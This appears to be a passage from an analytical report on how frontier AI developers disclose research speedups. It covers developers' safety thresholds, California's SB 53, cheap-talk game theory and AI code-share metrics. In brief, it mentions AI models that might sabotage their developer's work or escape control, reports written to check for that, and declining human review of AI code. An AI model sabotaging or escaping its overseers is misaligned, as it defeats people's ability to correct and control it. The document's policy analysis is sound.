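The wording has also changed often. Anthropic added an AI research threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one part for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that this could have meant either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if the overall pace is steady or slowing,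 even if AI is the only thing keeping the pace up.

The July change affects what readers can infer about a speedup from a statement about the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved a developer's pace, but AI keeps it at its old level. The research speedup is 2, but the pace has not doubled, so the threshold is not met. The developer could truthfully report that it was below the threshold even though AI was doubling the speed of its research.

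Other developers have drawn their lines elsewhere. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, each have two levels:

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
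| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

The same facts could therefore put a company over one threshold and well short of another. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had reached 1.9 times its earlier rate. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy and to Google DeepMind's example, but far below the fivefold acceleration at OpenAI's higher level. The comparison is only approximate because the companies use different baselines. If one developer has crossed its threshold and another has not, an investor cannot conclude that the first is ahead.

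### What crossing the line requires, and who decides

A threshold gives a firm a reason to hide information only if crossing it brings burdensome requirements. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger security at its lower level and a halt to further development at its higher level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind also calls for stronger security at both of its levels.

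Anthropic's requirements are milder than the words "catastrophic risk" might suggest. Its policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor insiders up to the chief executive could cause a catastrophe with its models, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals in training. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI then searches for problems, and regular alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

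Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, though it may pause in others. The first is when it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

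The consequences of crossing the threshold therefore depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. If rivals are close behind and less careful, its policy requires it to publish and explain, but not to stop. If it has a clear lead, crossing could mean a delay. If Anthropic told investors that nobody could catch up, that would also be evidence that the clause on delay applies. This gives a leading developer a reason to sound confident about its speedup but cautious about its lead.

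Crossing a threshold also changes what Anthropic must disclose. Under its policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discusses in it whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, so it can't stay silent on the question without breaking or changing the policy. Below the threshold, it can redact the report heavily without external review. Once it crosses the threshold, a report with important redactions must go to at least one external reviewer, who sees a nearly complete version, publishes an assessment and comments on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic chooses the reviewer with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives the reports. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company.

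Anthropic's own staff make the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if its argument relies heavily on the claim that the risk is small compared with the risk other developers already impose. An external reviewer can disagree publicly but cannot overrule anyone. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

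Under this arrangement, a firm that would rather not cross the threshold does not have to hide a number if it can reasonably judge that the number falls short. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so two careful people could easily put the same company on opposite sides of a threshold of 2.

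One remedy is to make fewer of a firm's duties depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in a small way when it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. These reports examine whether Anthropic's models might undermine its work. The current policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible. Several such thresholds would come closer to the theoretical model, in which the burden rose gradually and no firm gained by staying silent.

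### Can anyone enforce these thresholds?

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust. A company that sets its own threshold can therefore change it as the evidence gets close to it, which a firm facing a regulator in Wagenhofer's model cannot do. Anthropic publishes each change and its reasons, so outsiders can judge whether a revision corrects a badly drafted test or avoids an inconvenient result, but they cannot reverse it.

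California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly turns company promises into legal duties. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and comply with what they have published. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the Californian law and takes effect in January 2027.

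SB 53 does not let California enforce everything in Anthropic's policy. The company addresses the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework, and it also keeps other legal requirements that differ from the policy in separate documents. The doubling test binds Anthropic under SB 53 only to the extent that the document it publishes to comply with the law includes the test. Even then, the law lets the developer choose the threshold and change it, provided the developer publishes the change with a justification.

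Both laws cover developers based on computing power and revenue, not on whether their research has accelerated. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as mass deaths or very large financial losses, that result from specified causes, including models that help with weapons or escape their developer's control. A speedup matters legally if it makes one of these outcomes more likely or if it appears in the developer's own framework. The European Union's AI Act also uses computing power, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations.

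A large developer's computing power and revenue already bring it under these laws, whether it publishes a higher speedup or hides one. It might still fear a future law, which legislators would write partly in response to what they read.

### Is the regulator really an opponent?

The main assumption in the threshold example is that the firm loses if the regulator acts, but some developers are asking for regulatory action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a deliberate pace for frontier AI, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. Such a speed limit would be a law triggered by acceleration or something close to it. Amodei is not asking for a halt, which he considers neither feasible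 nor desirable.

Such a law could even benefit a developer, because it would bind rivals too, as in the earlier example of required human review. Anthropic's policy likewise favours outside governance of all relevant developers.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's earlier call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In the United States, several firms are therefore asking for restraint that the government is reluctant to impose, which partly reverses their usual roles.

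A company risks little by asking for a law that the president is likely to block, and it can support regulation in general while fighting any particular rule. Companies' positions on bills that might pass are better evidence of their views, and these positions are more mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor later vetoed. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53. So whether the regulator is an opponent seems to depend on the developer and the rule.

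If the regulator in the threshold example is hostile but might not impose the rule, the firm weighs the rule's expected cost. A rule that costs 50 makes partial silence possible only if the regulator is at least 85% likely to impose it, which brings the expected cost to about 42.4. The chance is surely lower under a president who has rejected new rules, so a developer risks little from the regulator by publishing a large speedup. Fear of rivals may still keep the developer quiet.

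Silence also protects a firm less if one developer's disclosure would trigger a rule for the whole industry, because the silent firm would still bear the cost if another developer disclosed. With a cost of 50, a chance of more than 15% that somebody else will disclose is enough to remove the partial equilibria. Frontier AI has several developers and at least one outside evaluator that publishes its findings, so a firm could not count on everyone else's silence.

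If the rule brings the developer a gain of 20 instead of a loss, the developer has no incentive to hide its figure. Proof raises the price of a firm above 60 and also triggers a rule the firm wants. Silence unravels in the ordinary way among firms below 60, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. This holds only if the figure can be checked. Otherwise a firm at 45, which would like the regulator to believe it was at 60, would claim 60 as readily as a firm that had reached it.

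## Can readers with opposed interests make a claim more believable?

Outsiders can check very little of most speedup claims. They can still learn something from such a claim if lying to one audience would hurt the firm with another. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this happens, using a model of cheap talk by a speaker with no reputation to protect.

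### Two states, two audiences

Suppose a developer knows whether its research speedup is high (state 1) or low (state 2), but investors and regulators do not. Each audience chooses between two actions, one that suits it if the speedup is high and one that suits it if the speedup is low. The developer's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience.

The developer gains v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2 if investors believe the truth instead of the opposite. It gains w1 in state 1 and w2 in state 2 if regulators do. A negative value means that the developer is better off when that audience is wrong about the state.

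If the developer talks to investors alone, it has no reason to lie as long as neither v1 nor v2 is negative. The same goes for regulators and the two w's. In public, it has to tell both audiences the same thing, so only the sums matter. Honest public talk is possible when

v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Investors | Regulators | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
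| High speedup | v1 = 6 | w1 = −4 | 2 |
| Low speedup | v2 = −3 | w2 = 5 | 2 |

A low-speedup developer would gain 3 by fooling investors, so investors would learn nothing from a private conversation. A high-speedup developer would save 4 by fooling regulators, so regulators would learn nothing from one either. If the low-speedup developer claims a high speedup in public, it gains 3 from investors but loses 5 with regulators. If the high-speedup developer publicly claims a low speedup, it saves 4 with regulators but loses 6 from investors. Either lie leaves the developer 2 worse off, so investors and regulators can believe a public claim even though they couldn't believe a private one.

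This depends on how much each audience matters to the firm. Suppose the developer is about to sell shares, which doubles what it could gain or lose with investors. The sums become 8 and −1. A low-speedup developer now exaggerates, because it gains 6 from investors and loses only 5 with regulators, so the claim is no longer credible. If the investor stakes are instead half their original size, the sums are −1 and 3.5, and a high-speedup developer would understate its results. With these numbers, the public claim is credible only while the investor stakes are between two thirds and five thirds of their original size.

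### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The numbers in the last column are again invented, with investors first.

| Case | Honest talk in private | Honest talk in public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | With both | Yes | (6, 3) and (4, 5) |
| One-sided discipline | With one only | Yes | (6, 3) and (−4, 5) |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes | (6, −3) and (−4, 5) |
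| Subversion | With one only | No | (3, 3) and (−4, 5) |
| No communication | With neither | No | (12, −6) and (−4, 5) |

If a developer would be honest with each audience in private, none of the four numbers is negative. Neither sum can then be negative, so the developer would also be honest in public. But a developer that would be honest in public would not necessarily be honest with each audience in private, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative, as happens under both kinds of discipline.

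One-sided discipline and subversion differ only in which relationship matters more to the speaker. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that would be honest with investors in private but would always try to discourage a potential entrant. If the firm cares more about raising capital, the entrant can learn from its public statements, which is one-sided discipline. If it cares more about keeping the entrant out, investors can't believe in public what they would have believed in private, which is subversion.

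Even when honest talk is possible, it may not happen. If readers ignore everything a firm says, the firm has no reason to say anything meaningful, so an uninformative equilibrium always exists. Whether the firm would try to change this depends on what the audiences do by default. Suppose both act as if the speedup is low when they hear nothing. A high-speedup developer then gets 0 from silence and 2 from being honest. It can point out that a low-speedup developer would lose by making the same statement, and Farrell and Gibbons think readers should accept that argument even if they weren't expecting it.

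Now suppose that investors act by default as if the speedup is high and regulators as if it is low. Silence is worth 6 to a high-speedup developer and 5 to a low-speedup one, while honest talk is worth only 2 to either, so both prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss who has chosen which of two employees to promote but tells neither, because he wants to keep both. A developer with enthusiastic investors and inactive regulators is in much the same position, since a credible statement in either direction would make either the investors less enthusiastic or the regulators more active.

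### Why opposed audiences are not enough

The claim in the example was credible because convincing investors of a high speedup was worth 6 to a developer that had one, but only 3 to a developer that did not. A claim is not necessarily credible just because investors like it and regulators don't.

If the developer's gain from each belief does not depend on the truth, then v2 = −v1 and w2 = −w1, so one sum is positive and the other negative unless both are zero. With (6, −6) for investors and (−4, 4) for regulators, the sums are 2 and −2, and every developer claims a high speedup. Honest talk is possible only if both sums are zero. Even then, the developer gains nothing by telling the truth, and a small change in either audience's stakes would give it a reason to lie.

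This is quite a serious problem for speedup claims. Owners who sell shares get the same price for a given investor belief whether or not it is true, and the rule in the threshold example cost every developer 50 regardless of its speedup. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a firm might speak credibly to a union and to bond-raters together. Their firm wants high ratings and low wage demands whatever the facts are, but for its claims to be credible, how much it wants them has to vary with the facts.

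Readers with opposed interests might make a speedup claim more believable, because a developer with a high speedup can turn new capital into more research and so may value investors' confidence more than a developer that would waste the money. But a mandatory review of AI-run experiments would probably slow a fast developer more than a slow one, which makes the claim less credible. If the fast developer loses 5 from the review and the slow one loses 4, the claim is still credible in the original example with sums of 1 and 1. If they lose 7 and 4, the fast developer would rather pass for a slow one.

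A third audience can also restore credibility. After the investor stakes doubled, the sums were 8 and −1. Suppose employees also hear the claim, and believing in a high speedup leads some to resign, which lowers the developer's payoff by 2 whether or not the claim is true. The sums become 6 and 1, and the claim is credible again, although no two of the three audiences would have been enough. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) describes a related case in which a politician is honest with voters only because of the need to be truthful with both foreign investors and the European Union.

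McLean also shows that one of Farrell and Gibbons' conclusions depends on there being only two possible states of the world. With three, a speaker may be able to convey some information to each audience in private but none to both in public. She calls this mutual subversion. Her example is a person explaining a plan to two sponsors who share its aim but want it carried out in opposite ways.

### Partly believable claims

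Speedups come in many sizes, so a claim may be credible only in rough terms. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) models the truth as a number between 0 and 1. The speaker wants each audience's response to match the truth, but each audience is biased towards a stronger or weaker response. When the speaker addresses them publicly, it behaves as if it faced a single audience with their average bias.

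Suppose regulators respond too strongly by 0.5 and investors too weakly by 0.5. If the developer spoke to each group privately, neither could learn anything, because it would be too tempted to understate its speedup to regulators and overstate it to investors. In public, the two biases average zero, so the developer can credibly state the exact figure. If only regulators were biased, the average would be 0.25 and no public claim would be credible, although investors would have believed the developer in private.

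The biases need not cancel exactly here, because the developer wants both audiences to respond more strongly when the truth is higher. If the regulators' bias is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average bias is 0.05. The developer can then credibly say which of three bands its speedup falls in: below about 0.53, from there to about 0.87, or higher. On balance this developer is tempted to understate, so the highest band is the narrowest and readers learn most when it reports a high figure.

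If the investors' bias is larger instead, at −0.6 against 0.5, the bands begin at 0, 0.13 and 0.47. A report of a low speedup is then quite precise, while "high" covers more than half of the scale. Which admission is revealing therefore depends on which audience matters more to the developer at the time.

### When money carries the message

Firms also reveal information through their actions, and opposed audiences often make those actions less informative. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, study a firm whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. The competitor's reaction to the contract changes the firm's profit. They find that the reasonable equilibria are those with the highest expected profit before the firm's type is known. Often these are all pooling equilibria, in which strong and weak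 firms choose the same contract.

Investors who price securities fairly overpay for some firms and underpay for others, but on average they pay what the firms are worth. So on average firms gain only from influencing the rival. The earlier example of a developer and a possible entrant roughly illustrates this. When the chance of a large gain was 30%, average profit was 58 if the rival learned nothing and 46 if it learned the truth, so by this standard developers with large and small gains should look alike. At 70%, the figures were 48 and 54, so they should reveal the truth.

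*Capital structure with countervailing incentives* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1997) replaces the competitor with a regulator that sets a utility's prices. The utility wants investors to think its costs are low and the regulator to think they are high. When the project to be financed is large, high-cost and low-cost utilities choose the same mix of debt and equity, because either would lose more with one audience by revealing its costs than it could gain with the other. For smaller projects, their choices may differ and reveal their costs.

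Firms with opposed incentives can still reveal what they know. *Strategic Financing and Information Revelation Amid Market Competition* models a firm that might borrow too much to impress lenders, or too little to avoid provoking a competitor. Under some conditions these incentives cancel out, and the firm borrows as much as it would have if it had nothing to hide.

### Does it work with real people?

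*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons' predictions on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a sender saw the result of a coin toss and reported "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. Each receiver then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 in groups of three, where both receivers saw the same message. The computer changed the groups and roles every round, and the students earned money according to their points.

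Each game with two receivers combined two of the one-receiver games. In the mutual-discipline game, the sender's gains from a receiver's correct belief were (−10, 20) with one receiver and (20, −10) with the other, which add up to (10, 10). In the next table, a message that carries no information would be true about half the time.

| Game | True messages in private, to each receiver | True messages in public | Receivers who acted on the public message |
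|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% and 96% | 100% | 98% and 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 97% and 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 95% and 92% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 22% and 69% |
| No communication | 72% and 63% | 56% | 55% and 70% |

Under mutual discipline, senders were much more honest in public than in private. Senders changed their behaviour as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons between private and public talk, and receivers did so in eight. In the mutual-discipline game, receivers had already believed more than 80% of the private messages, though these were barely more reliable than chance, so the public setting improved the messages far more than it increased belief in them.

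Receivers failed most under one-sided discipline, where the public message was true 92% of the time but the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on it only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver, who kept the sender honest. Under subversion, the receiver with no conflict made a similar error, acting on only 22% of messages though 80% were true. Receivers made fewer mistakes with practice, especially in the games they found hardest.

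The students in the experiment could see exactly what the sender stood to gain from each receiver. An official reading a speedup claim has to guess how much the developer cares about its investors, and gets few chances to learn from mistakes. So the experiment is good evidence that having two audiences can make speakers more honest, but weaker evidence that readers of a real claim would notice the added honesty.

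### Are warnings admissions or advertisements?

People disagree about how to take the warnings developers sometimes give that their own AI is becoming dangerous. In the essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warn that AI capable of developing its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that some observers asked whether the essay was also meant to create hype, as Anthropic had just filed confidential paperwork for a share sale. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used talk of safety to get rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this description.

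A developer that warns about its own technology invites regulation and may frighten its staff, so it presumably means what it says. Courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony about a statement that damaged the speaker's own interests on similar grounds, that people rarely invent such things. Favaro and Clark also argue for involving people outside AI companies in the decisions, which a company with something to hide might avoid.

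The best reply is that the warning is not clearly against the developer's interest. An investor can take the same statement that alarms an official as evidence that the product is powerful, and the official may do nothing. In the original example, regulators keep a low-speedup developer honest only if they are at least 60% likely to act on what they believe. If the chance is 20%, the developer expects to lose 1 with regulators by exaggerating but still gains 3 from investors. Developers therefore risk less by issuing warnings under a president who has rejected new rules, which makes those warnings less convincing.

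Sacks's accusation goes further, since it implies that the developer would also profit from the regulators' response, which reverses the signs in the regulators' column. With gains of (6, −3) from investors and (4, −5) from regulators, the sums are 10 and −8, so any developer would issue the warning, whatever its real speedup. Both audiences would then reward the warning, and neither would offset the incentive the other creates.

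But even if Sacks is right about the motive, that makes the warning uninformative, not false, because a developer with a dangerous system would say the same thing. The rules would also bind Anthropic, and a plan to capture a regulator makes little sense if the government does not intend to regulate. A reader who considers only the developer's motive also risks making the same mistake as the students who ignored the second receiver.

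Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals do too does not settle the matter either. Nolan notes that in February the company had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Both positions may be sensible, but they mean the warning committed the company to very little.

Evidence about other developers would be more useful. If those with little acceleration issue equally dramatic warnings, the warnings are not evidence of speedups. If they stay quiet despite having as much to gain from investors, something must be deterring them, and the warnings that do appear deserve more weight. Outsiders would need independent estimates for several developers to make this comparison, and METR's estimate covers only one.

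Readers can look for statements that go against a company's stronger temptation. For a company about to sell shares, with little prospect of new rules, that is probably the temptation to exaggerate. The most believable sentence in Anthropic's essay may therefore be its admission that the eightfold increase in code per engineer "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. A sceptic could reply that informed readers would have discounted the number anyway, so Anthropic lost little by admitting this.

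## What does the share of code written by AI tell each reader?

Code share is probably the speedup figure that technology executives quote most often, and Google's has tripled in 18 months. These are the main public claims:

| Date | Speaker and setting | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on an earnings call | AI generates more than a quarter of new code |
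| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at Meta's LlamaCon developer conference | AI wrote perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories |
| April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at the same event | A forecast that AI might do half of Meta's development within about a year |
| April 2026 | Google, updating its own figure | 75% of new code, up from 50% the previous autumn |
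| June 2026 | Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May |

Pichai was talking to shareholders and analysts, while Nadella and Zuckerberg were talking to developers who might build on their companies' products. Anthropic cited its figure in an essay that warned about the company's own technology.

Pichai and Nadella also worded their claims differently. Pichai's figure of a quarter was a share of new code, which engineers had then "reviewed and accepted". Nadella spoke of the code stored in Microsoft's repositories, which, taken literally, includes everything people wrote before AI tools existed. If a firm has ten million old lines of code and AI writes all of the one million lines added this year, AI's share is 100% of new code but only about 9% of all code.

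In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. When the first deadline passed in September 2025, AI was writing only about 50% of code even at Google, so the forecast was wrong for software in general. Amodei said that October that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in only 17% of proposed changes to open-source AI research projects, although this is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace.

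Some companies did reach the share Amodei predicted a little later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where AI's share of proposed changes reached about 90% in April 2026, seven months after Amodei's first deadline. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant or how to count it, so both he and his critics could claim to be right.

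### How the count changes the number

In June 2024, Google's engineers reported that AI was completing half of the characters in its code. Four months later, Pichai gave a figure of just over a quarter. AI use at Google had surely not halved, so the two figures were most likely calculated differently. The engineers counted only characters that people typed or accepted from AI suggestions, and left out anything pasted.

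An example with invented numbers shows how much AI's share can depend on what is counted. A team merges ten changes in a week. AI writes all of two changes, at 400 lines each. The other eight are 50 lines each, and engineers write them except for 10 lines in each that they accept from AI suggestions. AI has therefore written 880 of the 1,200 merged lines. An ordinary program generated 100 of the remaining 320. AI also writes 1,800 lines of experimental scripts that nobody merges.

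| What the firm counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Merged changes that AI wrote entirely | 20% |
| Merged lines | 73% |
| Merged lines, leaving out those from the ordinary program | 80% |
| All lines, including the experimental scripts | 89% |
| Merged changes containing any AI-written lines | 100% |

All five figures accurately describe the same week. Anthropic's figures differ in a similar way. Its leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code. The figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged into production, the code that the company's working systems run on. Anthropic calls this measure more conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that no person wrote by hand either.

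The 90% figure for the company that He and colleagues studied is a share of code changes, not lines. It relies on the company's own label for changes it attributes to AI, and the researchers could not observe how the company applied that label. So a reader can't conclude that this company uses AI more than Anthropic or Google does.

### Why code share is not research speed

Suppose that coding takes 30% of a research team's time, and AI removes 80% of that. AI then saves 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the team's total time, so research goes

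1 / (1 − 0.24) = 1.32 times as fast.

This calculation depends on how much of the team's time went on coding and how much of that time AI saves, not on the share of code AI wrote. Amdahl's law limits this team's speedup from faster coding to a factor of 1.43. Dubach (2026), a blogger, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If the same range holds for AI research, which is far from certain, removing 80% of coding time gives a speedup of 1.25 to 1.39.

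Suppose a second team has the same code share, but its engineers spend so long instructing the AI and checking its work that they save only 20% of their coding time. Its research goes 1.06 times as fast. A third team has a code share of zero, but it uses AI to choose better experiments and so saves a quarter of the time it spends on work other than coding. Its research goes 1.21 times as fast.

These calculations assume that people keep doing the same work. With AI, they often take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. AI may save days on the dashboard while adding little to the research. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI,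 depending on how METR phrased the question. The answers are self-reported, and METR suspects that some of the highest are exaggerated.

### What happened to output

The company in He and colleagues' study tried to use AI to increase measurable output. In June 2025, its technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging) per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on how much AI its staff could use. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

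Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. The researchers' main estimate of the gain linked to AI use is a factor of 1.46, most of which built up gradually as developers used the tools more. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so staff do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

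The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. The simplest comparison gives an average gain of 42% after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give about 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But they consider the company an unusually favourable case, so gains at other firms are probably smaller. Even at this company, where AI wrote about 90% of the code, pull requests rose by less than half.

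Pull requests are still some way from a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see how much of the extra code became released software. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

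| What the researchers counted | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A firm could truthfully announce any of these multiples. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does not easily make up for a lack of the other.

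A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on code and human effort, shows what that implies. If the amount of code grows by a factor of c and human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

((c⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 17.3 raises output by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in app usage. Their data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which includes much of an AI lab's code. An experiment can be useful to researchers even if nobody releases its code, so the figure for releases may understate the gain in research.

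Earlier data show a similar gap between the share of code written by AI and the gain in output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to over 30 million commits. They attributed 29% of the functions from US developers to AI, but estimated that AI coding raised quarterly output by only 3.6%.

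Randomised trials should give a clearer answer, but they are becoming harder to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

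METR (2026) considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed the work AI helps with most.

METR's latest measurement, from November 2026, avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

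That figure compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. But it does illustrate a problem with code share, which can never exceed 100%. If AI writes 90% of the code with either model, the newer one could make the work 1.8 times as fast without changing the share. Code share rose quickly while AI was taking over the typing, but even large gains after that will barely change it.

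### Why executives like the figure

Executives can cite the share of code written by AI to impress investors and customers without revealing much to rivals or regulators. Investors are likely to infer that the firm will need fewer engineers for the same work, but the saving may be smaller than they expect once the cost of AI tools is included. If a firm releases 30% more software with the same staff, its labour cost per release falls by 23%. If it also spends the equivalent of a fifth of its wage bill on AI tools, the combined cost per release falls by only 8%.

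AI coding tools can become expensive. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

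For customers, the figure is a product demonstration, since Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools. Rivals learn little from it because they have similar tools and can't tell from the number how a firm uses its own. Code share is therefore quite safe to publish, but the spread of these tools should also make investors less impressed by it. The company that reached about 90% sells customer-support software, so a high share doesn't distinguish a leading AI lab from an ordinary business that has bought its product.

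Employees are the audience most likely to take the figure badly, as a sign of job losses. That may be one reason executives add that engineers still review the code.

Publishing the share of code written by AI also seems to carry little regulatory risk. None of the AI research thresholds described earlier from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentions this share, and neither do the tests that decide which developers the Californian, New York and European laws cover. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model.

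Counts of code can still serve as evidence of acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's later assessment of Anthropic drew on lines of code and pull requests, among many other kinds of data. But a firm that announces that AI writes 75%, or even 100%, of its code has not admitted to crossing any of these thresholds. A firm that would otherwise stay silent to avoid triggering a rule can therefore publish its code share as good news without revealing whether it has crossed one.

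Regulators could learn more from how much AI-written code people check than from how much code AI writes. As AI use grew at the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

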